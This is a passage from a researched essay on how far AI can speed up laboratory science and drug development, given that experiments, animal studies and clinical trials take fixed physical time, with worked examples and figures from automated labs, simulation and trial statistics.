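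The two explanations also overlap, because physical time is one reason checking is hard. A proof checker can grade thousands of attempts while a biologist waits for one culture to grow, so slow experiments delay the training of models as well as the research.

The two explanations have different implications for the laboratory sciences. If the main obstacle is that models cannot be trained through repeated practice, it should weaken as developers find ways to train them on past experiments, simulations or experts' judgements, and biology could speed up even if laboratories remain as slow as they are today. If the main obstacle is the experiments themselves, research would still have to wait for each result, and a much better-trained model could speed it up only by reducing the number of experiments needed.

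## How long do experiments take, and can AI make do with fewer?

The time a laboratory takes to answer a question depends on how many rounds of experiments it needs and how long each round lasts. AI can shorten the rounds by having robots work day and night, and it can reduce the number of rounds by extracting more information from each result. Neither helps much when the experiment itself is slow and has to happen at least once.

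### Rounds and time per round

When each experiment depends on the result of the one before,

time to a result = number of rounds × (time to design + time to run + time to analyse).

Suppose a biologist needs ten rounds of experiments, each with 2 days of thinking and 14 days of cell growth. The project takes 160 days. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes 140 days. If AI also chooses tests so well that five rounds are enough, the project takes 70 days.

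Even a perfect reasoner needs some minimum number of rounds, as in a game of twenty questions. If there are N possible answers and each round can turn out in k different ways, then

fewest rounds that guarantee an answer = log N ÷ log k, rounded up.

Finding the right answer among 1,024 possibilities takes ten rounds of yes-or-no tests if each test rules out half of those remaining. Intelligence can reduce the number of rounds. A researcher might use old data to rule out most of the answers in advance, or design a test with four possible outcomes instead of two. Money can also reduce the number without any extra intelligence, since a laboratory with 1,024 incubators could test every possibility at once.

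| Change to the project | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 160 days |
| Thinking takes no time | 10 | 140 days |
| Old data also rule out all but 32 answers | 5 | 70 days |
| Each test also has four possible outcomes | 3 | 42 days |
| Or: thinking takes no time and every answer gets its own incubator | 1 | 14 days |

Real projects take longer than this because measurements are noisy and need to be repeated. However much intelligence or equipment is available, the project takes at least 14 days unless the old data already contain the answer.

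### How long the physical steps take

Much laboratory work is quick apart from one slow step. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes materials by mixing and heating powders. It is an automated laboratory, where robots run experiments chosen by software, often an AI model. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for materials that air would spoil. Heating takes 21 hours on average, while measuring out the powders takes about 19 minutes per sample, mixing them takes 20 minutes, and grinding the product and preparing it for X-ray analysis takes 37 minutes.

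Biology experiments involve similar waits. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues usually let their protein-making mixtures react for 20 hours. They also had to grow bacteria overnight before starting the larger fermentation that supplied one of the ingredients. Human cells in a dish often take about a day to divide, so a single edited cell needs about 20 days to become a million. A single experiment to find a protein's structure from crystals can take months, according to Duraisamy (2025) in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*.

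Animal studies are slower still. Under the OECD's guidelines for testing chemicals, rats receive a substance for 90 days in a general toxicity study and normally for 24 months in a cancer study. The longest waits are for instruments that have to be built first. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994 and first circulated beams in it in September 2008.

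### What robots speed up

Robots mainly raise throughput. In the laboratory that Fei and colleagues describe, two furnaces hold up to six samples each, as long as all six need the same heating. When both are full, they average one sample every 1.75 hours, but each sample still spends 21 hours in the furnace. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* puts the A-Lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. This must also refer mostly to throughput, because using a robot doesn't make a furnace work faster. At the drug company Recursion, robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells in plates of 1,536 tiny wells.

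OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, tested how well a language model could direct such a laboratory. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the molecular machinery from broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each holding four copies of 78 different mixtures. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then combined the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed in each well. GPT-5 used these results to design the next round.

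The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost of a gram of protein fell to $422, from the previous record of $698.

The chemical reaction took up very little of those six months. A round took about a month on average. In the second half of the project, a round took about 20 days, and the 20-hour reaction was about 4% of that time. If every round had taken three days, the project would have taken less than three weeks.

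Smith and colleagues don't break down the remaining time, but they describe a good deal of work by staff, who prepared, loaded and unloaded the ingredients and wrote the robots' instructions. Staff also changed some of the stock solutions after the robots dispensed them unevenly, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, redesigned the DNA and found a better way to prepare the bacterial extract. The rounds were also large, with 146 plates in the first, and plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. More equipment, staff and planning could shorten most of these delays, so physical time was not yet the main limit on this project.

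It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. Results jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and a new paper describing the previous record, and started using the better DNA and extract. Before it had the paper, GPT-5 had proposed several ingredients that turned out to be important in the record mixture, which suggests it could work out some of the chemistry for itself. The mixture may not suit every protein. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the project still needed experienced people to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients.

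AI can take over some of this human work. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out the steps of one experiment for a robot. Researchers there have built an AI agent that quickly turns a scientist's goals into instructions for the robot (PNNL 2026). If the experiment then runs overnight, the agent saves far more time than a faster robot would.

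Recovering from physical mishaps is harder to automate. Scientific American reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab at night, the robots often can't recover, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. Fei and colleagues still sealed X-ray samples and loaded test cells by hand. They considered full automation feasible but chose a mixture of manual and automated steps because of cost, reliability and flexibility. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, concludes that language models can complete parts of the experimental cycle in a limited set-up, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a general AI scientist that works unattended.

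### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

Fast experiments save little time if scientists can't trust the analysis. In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable or nearly so, and the researchers knew of no earlier recipe for 52 of them. Models trained on published recipes proposed the first attempts, and other software revised the ones that failed. To identify each product, the A-Lab's software compared the way the powder scattered X-rays with the pattern expected from the target.

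A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. In their view, the software had misinterpreted most of the X-ray patterns, often because it had not properly checked whether a known compound fitted better. The predictions also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in a crystal, but two elements often share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

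The A-Lab team later conceded part of this, though correcting the record took them more than a year. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand and found that the A-Lab had reached the correct conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They had dropped one more compound because it was in the training data by mistake. The two groups still disagree about how well the software identified the A-Lab's products, but the claim that the A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials in 17 days no longer stands.

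The 2026 version of the A-Lab had a more practical goal, which was to find possible battery materials that had the right crystal structure and also conducted lithium ions well. Agents based on GPT-5 chose the compositions. Over 352 samples, the success rate rose fourfold, from one of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed to four of the last 75, but with so few successes the increase could easily be chance. The project shows that agents can keep an automated laboratory supplied with sensible experiments, but not yet that they learn quickly from the results.

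### Getting more from each experiment

A better reasoner might need fewer experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes this argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. It accepts that very fast thinkers would have to wait for results, but argues that they could find ways to wait less. Old observations may already contain the answer. One complicated test may answer several questions at once, if untangling the data is easier than running separate tests. A quicker test may be just as reliable, or many quick, unreliable tests may together give a reliable result. A designer who can't tell which of ten theories is right can sometimes build a device that works under all of them.

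Engineers already behave this way when tests are expensive. Programmers can try a change in seconds, so they release software that doesn't quite work and then repair it. Builders of space probes can't do that, so they spend years getting a probe right and equip it with instruments they can repurpose from the ground.

The comparison works best where people understand the science. Space engineers can calculate an orbit years ahead because they know the laws of motion, and they test the parts thoroughly on the ground before launch. Biologists have no equally reliable theory of the cell. Better reasoning might eventually produce one, but it would take experiments to test it.

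The supplement's main historical example is Einstein's theory of gravity, which shows how old data can replace a new experiment. Astronomers tested its prediction that the sun bends starlight during an eclipse in 1919, eight years after Einstein first suggested such a test. But careful physicists already had good reason to believe the theory, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before. The example also shows that even one of the best reasoners in history could be wrong for years. Einstein's 1911 prediction was only half the correct value, and he found the error through further reasoning when he completed the theory in 1915.

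The supplement also cites the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take 15 years but finished two years early. Researchers did most of the work in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. Faster thinkers might have found those methods sooner, but they would still have had to build the equipment.

The A-Lab's software provides some direct evidence of how well current models choose experiments. In 2023 it kept a record of which compounds had reacted with each other. If a new recipe led to the same intermediate compounds as an earlier one, the software could skip the rest of the experiment, because the outcome was already known. This reduced the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

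In the September 2026 paper *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues had GPT-5.5 search for the best temperature for growing a thin film of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. It chose one temperature at a time and wrote down a prediction for each. The researchers made it alternate between temperatures it predicted would work and temperatures it predicted would fail, to keep it from looking only for confirmation.

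GPT-5.5 first chose 600 °C, which produced almost no crystal order. It then predicted that the best temperature would be lower and that 700 °C would fail, but the film made at 700 °C was well ordered. In the tenth experiment, it predicted that 650 °C would fail, but that film was the best so far. Three experiments later it found the best temperature of the search, 670 °C, and it used the rest of its 18 experiments mostly to check the surrounding range. The two most useful results came from tests that GPT-5.5 had predicted would fail, so the experiments were necessary to correct wrong predictions from its general knowledge of chemistry.

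A chemist with enough equipment could have found the same temperature sooner without AI. Growing eleven films at once, one every 50 degrees from 250 to 750 °C, would have shown that 650 °C was the most promising. A second batch of eight, spaced every 10 degrees around 650 °C, would have included 670 °C. That makes 19 films, almost the same number, but in two rounds instead of 18. Choosing well matters more when there are many variables, because each one multiplies the number of combinations. Five ingredients with eleven possible amounts each can make 161,051 mixtures, too many to test even at Ginkgo's pace.

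Models differ greatly in how many experiments they use. ARIA, a British research funding agency, asked them to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material in a simulation, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15 (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*). When the models could write their own analysis programs, GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments on average and Gemini 3.1 used about 159. Gemini 3.1 also made the best materials on average, so at least some of the extra experiments may have been worthwhile.

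ARIA also asked models to discover the laws of invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Newer models found more of the rules. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. The experiments were simulated, so the models didn't have to wait for cells to grow or a furnace to heat up. The main limit was the models' own skill as scientists, which should improve, and both models are already out of date.

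### Replacing experiments with simulation

Simulation can remove whole rounds of experiments. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, thinks this is how AI will contribute most to science. Like DeBardeleben, she sees testing as the bottleneck. In *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026), she argued that a model that only proposes more ideas adds to the number of candidates without identifying the ones that work.

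In many fields scientists know the equations that govern a process but can't solve them quickly. To simulate the flow of a liquid, for example, a conventional program divides space into a fine grid and calculates step by step how each cell affects its neighbours. A neural operator, a kind of neural network that Anandkumar's team invented, learns to go directly from the starting conditions to the solution. It trains on real measurements or on many examples that a conventional program has already solved, and researchers can also penalise outputs that violate the known equations. Because it learns a continuous function instead of values at fixed grid points, it can calculate the answer at any resolution. Anandkumar reports that in many areas neural operators are 10,000 to a million times as fast as conventional programs.

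Bacteria can swim up the inside of a catheter, a tube that doctors insert into the body, and cause infections. Researchers used a neural operator to simulate how bacteria move in the flowing liquid and to design an inner shape meant to stop them. The new catheter reduced bacterial contamination about a hundredfold and needed only one set of physical experiments. Engineers would normally build and test many versions.

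Weather forecasting could not avoid measurement in this way. FourCastNet, a weather model based on neural operators, is tens of thousands of times as fast as traditional weather models and about as accurate. It was trained on about 50,000 samples of past weather. That is a small dataset compared with the text used to train a language model, but it took about forty years to collect. The dataset, ERA5, combines satellite observations with physical calculations, so it also depends on decades of earlier work on weather physics.

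AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended even more heavily on measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and there are far too many possible shapes to search. AlphaFold learned how sequence relates to shape from known examples instead of simulating the physics of folding, as Manyika (2026) describes in *Introductory Notes*. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

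The known examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories have been adding to since 1971. It held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold. Even at one month per structure, measuring them would have taken 14,000 years of laboratory work, divided among thousands of scientists over half a century. In return, AlphaFold has predicted more than a thousand structures for every one measured. But few fields have an archive like this. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, told Scientific American that he would like to create comparable data on human disease, but worried that researchers would train models on existing data because it is cheaper.

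### What simulation leaves out

Amodei's point about chaotic systems, in which small errors compound, applies to simulations too. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, then

extra days of useful forecast = d × log₂(improvement in accuracy at the start).

If a forecast's error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately extends the forecast by 6.6 days, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately extends it by only 20. A faster model doesn't change this, but it can run a forecast many times from slightly different starting points to estimate how likely each outcome is. FourCastNet's latest version does this up to 60 days ahead. These probabilities are enough for many purposes, such as deciding how strong to build a bridge, but anyone who needs to know what a particular storm will do has to wait and observe it.

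Missing data cause a different problem, which more intelligence may partly solve. Anandkumar notes that some AI weather models fail to predict extreme events too rare to appear in the training data, and that protein predictions are worse for protein families the data cover poorly. Known physics can fill some of these gaps, but not all. Schrödinger's equation describes how all ordinary matter behaves, yet solving it exactly for a molecule with about a hundred electrons would take current methods longer than the age of the universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and need measurements to find where these go wrong. In the A-Lab dispute, for example, the calculations behind the lab's targets left out the disorder that is common in real crystals.

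Even a good prediction usually needs confirming. Duraisamy, an engineer at the University of Michigan, calls the separation between computer models and the world the "reality gap", and argues that no purely computational system could discover all truths about nature. He bases this partly on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but those concern what a fixed set of axioms can prove, not how many measurements a scientist needs to make. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that logic alone can't choose between two theories that fit all existing observations but disagree about the next experiment.

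But confirming a result takes far less time than discovering it. In the worked example, a simulation that reduced the project to a single confirming test would cut it from 160 days to 14. So even if results must be checked against reality, future projects may not need as many experiments as past ones did.

### Which experiments shrink most and least

Design work speeds up most where scientists know the equations and can simulate them well. The catheter is one example, and the same approach should work for many pumps, wings and antennas. A few days of computing and one physical test can replace years of building and testing prototypes. If the test fails, the designers have to go back to the simulation, but they learn where it was wrong.

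Optimising a mixture or a process can also become much faster when the physical step takes hours, as in the Ginkgo project. Scientists don't need a complete theory, because robots can test thousands of combinations at once. Most of the present delay comes from planning, supplies and repairs. Going from six months to a few weeks would require a more reliable laboratory with enough instruments, but no new science. Whether AI could help build those quickly is a separate question.

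Experiments with furnaces or slow-growing cells speed up less, because each round still takes hours or weeks. A laboratory can run more samples in parallel, and a better reasoner can reduce the number of rounds, perhaps from ten to three. The savings are smallest when each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, a biologist may have to edit a gene and grow the altered cells before deciding what to edit next.

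Experiments are hardest to shorten when they measure the effects of time itself. A battery maker can't directly observe ten years of ageing in less than ten years, but can estimate its effects sooner by heating the battery. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming, so storing a battery 40 °C hotter would compress ten years of ageing into less than eight months. The estimate is reliable only if the heat speeds up the usual damage without causing a new kind.

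Biologists have fewer such shortcuts. A 90-day study in rats might replace a two-year cancer study if early changes in the tissue reliably predicted later tumours. For familiar kinds of chemical, records from past studies may already contain enough evidence to establish this link, and AI could search them at little cost. For a new kind of chemical, researchers would have to run at least one full-length study to find out whether the early changes still predicted tumours. The same difficulty arises in human trials, where it may take years to find out whether a treatment has worked.

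## What does drug development show about the time limit?

Developing a new medicine takes thinking, laboratory work, animal studies, several rounds of human trials and a government review, mostly in that order. Drug development is therefore one of the hardest tests of the idea that cheap intelligence will speed up discovery. Clinical development, which runs from the first human trial to approval, took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. So far AI has mainly shortened the work before human trials begin.

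### From target to medicine

Development usually starts with a target, typically a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on it, improve the most promising ones and test them in cells and animals. A company then tests its candidate in people. Phase I checks safety and dosing, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in enough patients to convince a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

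AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces the FDA's guide to the size and length of each clinical trial phase. *AI in Drug Discovery* puts the usual time from target to Phase I at three to six years. Santoro (2026), an opinion article on investment in AI drugs, gives an average cost for each kind of study.

| Stage | What fills the time | Usual length | Share that go on | Cost per study |
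|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to Phase I | Thinking, laboratory work, animal tests | 3–6 years | Very few | – |
| Phase I (20–100 people) | Recruitment, watching for side effects | Several months | 50–70% | $4 million |
| Phase II (up to several hundred) | Recruitment, waiting for outcomes | Several months to 2 years | 33–40% | $13 million |
| Phase III (300–3,000) | Recruitment, waiting for outcomes | 1–4 years | 25–58% | $20 million or more |
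| FDA review | Regulators checking the evidence | 6–10 months once accepted | Most | – |

The lower Phase III success rate comes from the FDA and the higher one from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. About one in ten candidates that enter Phase I becomes an approved drug.

At the midpoints of these ranges, three trials and a review take about five years, half the actual median. Some drugs need several trials in one phase. Companies also lose time between trials while they analyse results, decide whether to continue and prepare the next study. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps had grown by three months. The median time to enrol patients also rose, from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolment in cancer trials got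 faster, but these trials made up a larger share of the total and take longer than most to fill.

Median clinical development time was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 years in 2024, so the rise to 10 may not last. Much of that time does not depend on how fast a disease or a drug acts.

Waiting is also expensive. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developing a drug cost $173 million on average between 2000 and 2018, or $516 million including the candidates that failed. Adding the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, raised the total to $879 million. By that estimate, tying up money for years accounts for about 40% of the cost of a new drug. Santoro uses a better-known figure of $2.6 billion, about three times as high.

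### What AI has changed

The clearest time savings from AI are in finding a drug candidate. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with generative AI, reports going from a target to a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months, for roughly $2.6 million. Santoro puts the traditional time at four to six years. The best-known result is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. It entered Phase I in 2022, about 30 months after AI identified its target, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*.

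In a Phase IIa trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. This is promising for a disease that normally gets worse, but the trial was short and had few patients on each dose. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in Phase III. That trial will give about 320 patients in China a year of treatment or placebo, and its registry entry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

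Even if all goes well, rentosertib will have spent about eight years in clinical development. The treatment periods in its two patient trials add up to only about 15 months. For the later trial to finish in October 2029, the last patient must start treatment a year earlier, which leaves about two years to recruit everyone. Each of the 47 centres needs to find only about one patient every four months. For this drug, finding patients faster would now save more time than better chemistry.

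Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It is debatable whether AI discovered the drug. Nimbus Therapeutics found the compound in 2020 by combining physics simulations with machine learning, and its research president rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI, is also in Phase III, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

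By November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, and several candidates had failed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. Recursion dropped its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not hold up.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first count of how AI-discovered drugs perform in clinical trials (*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*). In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, far above the historical rate of about half. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the historical average (sample sizes from *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*). With so few drugs, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%,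 so the result is compatible with a large improvement or none.

Newer data show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies recently had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above comparable programmes, but did no better than those programmes in Phase II. Roland cautions that the AI-enabled group was also small and that success rates across the industry had not changed.

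One explanation is that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the theory of the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing molecules with suitable drug properties but can't yet tell whether acting on a given target will help patients. AI companies may also have chosen easier problems. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, critics note that most of these companies' programmes use well-studied biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

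Better results in Phase I save relatively little money. With success rates of 40% in Phase II and 58% in Phase III, each approved drug requires an average of 4.3 candidates in Phase II. If Phase I success rises from 50% to 87.5%, companies need about five Phase I studies per approval instead of nearly nine. At Santoro's prices, that saves $15 million out of about $125 million. A higher success rate in Phase II would save much more because it would also reduce the number of Phase II studies.

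### If discovery took no time

Suppose a drug takes 4.5 years, the middle of the usual range, to get from target to Phase I, and another 10 years to win approval.

| Scenario | Before Phase I | Phase I to approval | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical drug | 4.5 years | 10 years | 14.5 years | – |
| Rentosertib's pace before Phase I | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 14% |
| Instant design, one year of safety tests | 1 | 10 | 11 | 24% |
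| Everything before Phase I instant | 0 | 10 | 10 | 31% |
| Trials and gaps take half as long | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |

If all the thinking and laboratory work before the first human test became instant and trials stayed the same, drug development would take 31% less time. This assumes that the work now takes 4.5 years. The saving would be 23% if it takes three years and 38% if it takes six. Even 38% is a modest gain for eliminating this whole stage, and halving clinical development would save about as much time.

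Cheaper discovery has also failed to make drug development more productive in the past. The tools for finding drugs improved greatly between 1950 and the 2010s, but the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research fell about 80-fold, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

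Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He estimated that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He expects AI to increase the rate of these discoveries tenfold, which would speed up the whole field.

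Amodei's main evidence is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

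CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity partly because we know what it led to. In the 1980s it was one of many unexplained oddities in bacteria, and most of the others did not revolutionize medicine. But the example still supports his argument, because millions of AI researchers could investigate a great many oddities.

Amodei doubted that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

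The forecast covers treatments as well as discoveries, so it also depends on faster trials. If clinical development still took 10 years, a drug that AI designed at the start of the decade would not reach patients until the end, leaving no time to use the results to design a better one. Amodei therefore assumes that a drug could get from start to finish in about a year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested cutting drug design from years to months or weeks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, warn that trials and other experiments could keep overall gains small for a long time.

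More drugs would also require more money and patients. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. Developing ten times as many would cost about $400 billion a year, at the $516 million per drug that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated. Researchers also already have trouble finding patients for trials. Amodei responds that much better drugs would need much smaller trials.

### What a stronger drug shortens

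Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to show that it does more good than harm. The mathematics supports him. For a trial that compares two equal groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect,

patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread of outcomes ÷ size of effect)².

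The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' outcomes vary. Because the formula squares the ratio, testing a drug with half the effect takes four times as many patients. Suppose a trial can recruit 40 patients a month and must follow each for a year.

| Effect, as a share of the spread | Patients in total | Recruitment | Recruitment plus follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 20 months | 32 months |
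| 0.4 | 200 | 5 months | 17 months |
| 0.8 | 50 | About 1 month | 13 months |

A drug four times as strong needs a sixteenth of the patients, but the trial still takes 13 months. Amodei suggested in an interview that trials might take a year. In response, Teslo argued that a drug's quality and the speed of its trial are largely separate. This understates how much a strong drug can reduce recruitment, but a stronger drug does not shorten the follow-up if doctors need to know how patients are doing after a year.

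It also doesn't reduce the number of people needed to find rare side effects. If none of the n people in a trial has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 3 in every n people. To rule out a side effect that affects more than one person in a thousand, a company must test the drug on about 3,000 people, even if the drug cures everyone.

Zasocitinib works so much better than a placebo that a trial of about 20 patients would usually be enough to prove it. Its Phase III findings covered nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Under international guidelines, companies normally test a drug for long-term use on at least 1,500 people, including 100 who take it for a year. In Takeda's comparison with a rival pill, deucravacitinib, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of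 patients, compared with 13.9% for the rival, according to Stein Gold's *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026). Showing that difference takes about 110 patients, compared with about 20 against a placebo. As treatments improve, new drugs have to beat better existing drugs, so trials may grow again.

Zasocitinib has a strong effect that shows within 16 weeks, and the FDA gave it priority review. It will still have taken about seven years to get from discovery to the FDA's decision, which is much faster than usual but far longer than one year.

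For some diseases, it takes years to find out whether a drug works. Osteoporosis weakens bones, and regulators have wanted proof that a drug prevents fractures. If only 2% of untreated patients break a bone during a trial, testing even a drug that prevents every fracture requires about 400 people per group. For realistic drugs, Teslo reports trials of 10,000 to 16,000 people that last three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Thanks to an unusually reliable rat model, 84% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III, but only two candidates remain in late-stage development because companies avoid the high cost of proving the benefit. Better drug design alone would not solve this problem. A drug that slows ageing might need decades of follow-up to show that people live longer.

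Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months, as an example of what is possible. Moderna injected its first volunteer on March 16, 2020, and received emergency authorisation on December 18, so the figure is about right. Full FDA approval came in January 2022. Although the vaccine was highly effective, the trial needed about 30,000 volunteers because few of them were likely to catch COVID-19 during the study. Only 196 had COVID-19 with symptoms during the main study period, 185 of them in the placebo group.

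The vaccines arrived quickly because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages that they normally run one after another, and the pandemic infected enough people for trials to produce results within months. The vaccines also built on years of earlier research into mRNA and coronaviruses. Institutions can therefore remove many years of delay when they want to, but few diseases get that much money and attention, and even fewer allow trials to produce results so quickly.

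Moderna gave its vaccine trial volunteers two doses four weeks apart and counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose. Approval after two months, which Amodei thought would have been long enough, would have meant relying on antibody levels or deliberately infecting volunteers.

### Ways to shorten the trials

The largest savings could come from surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that predict whether patients will benefit. Bone density, for example, could stand in for fractures. Some blood cancers already have accepted surrogates, and Teslo cites a 2015 study that found these cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. AI can search old trial data for new surrogates, but different companies hold that data and gain little by sharing it. Researchers also spent 12 years trying to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate.

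A drug may improve a surrogate measurement without helping the patient. In a four-year trial published in 1990, fluoride raised the density of women's spines by 35% but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and it increased fractures elsewhere. Regulators can approve a drug on a surrogate and require proof of benefit later, but patients may then spend years taking a drug that doesn't help them. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on this basis in 2011 and withdrew approval only in 2023, after a larger trial had found no benefit.

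Adaptive trials save time by letting researchers drop a failing dose, add a treatment or stop early as results come in, following rules set in advance. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments at once and found within about 100 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. But frequent checks increase the risk of a false success. If researchers test a useless drug five times during a trial and apply the usual 5% standard each time, they have about a 14% chance of declaring that it works. Stricter thresholds correct this, but a trial that stops early still collects less evidence on safety.

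Companies could also begin human trials sooner. In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, and the company notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States, where companies also apply to the FDA. The greater benefit may be the human data from small, quick trials, which AI models need to get better at choosing targets.

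The safety objection is that a second reviewer sometimes catches what the first missed. In 2006, an experimental antibody caused organ failure in six healthy volunteers in London at a dose 500 times smaller than the one that had been safe in animals. Teslo would still require FDA approval for riskier treatments, such as new gene therapies.

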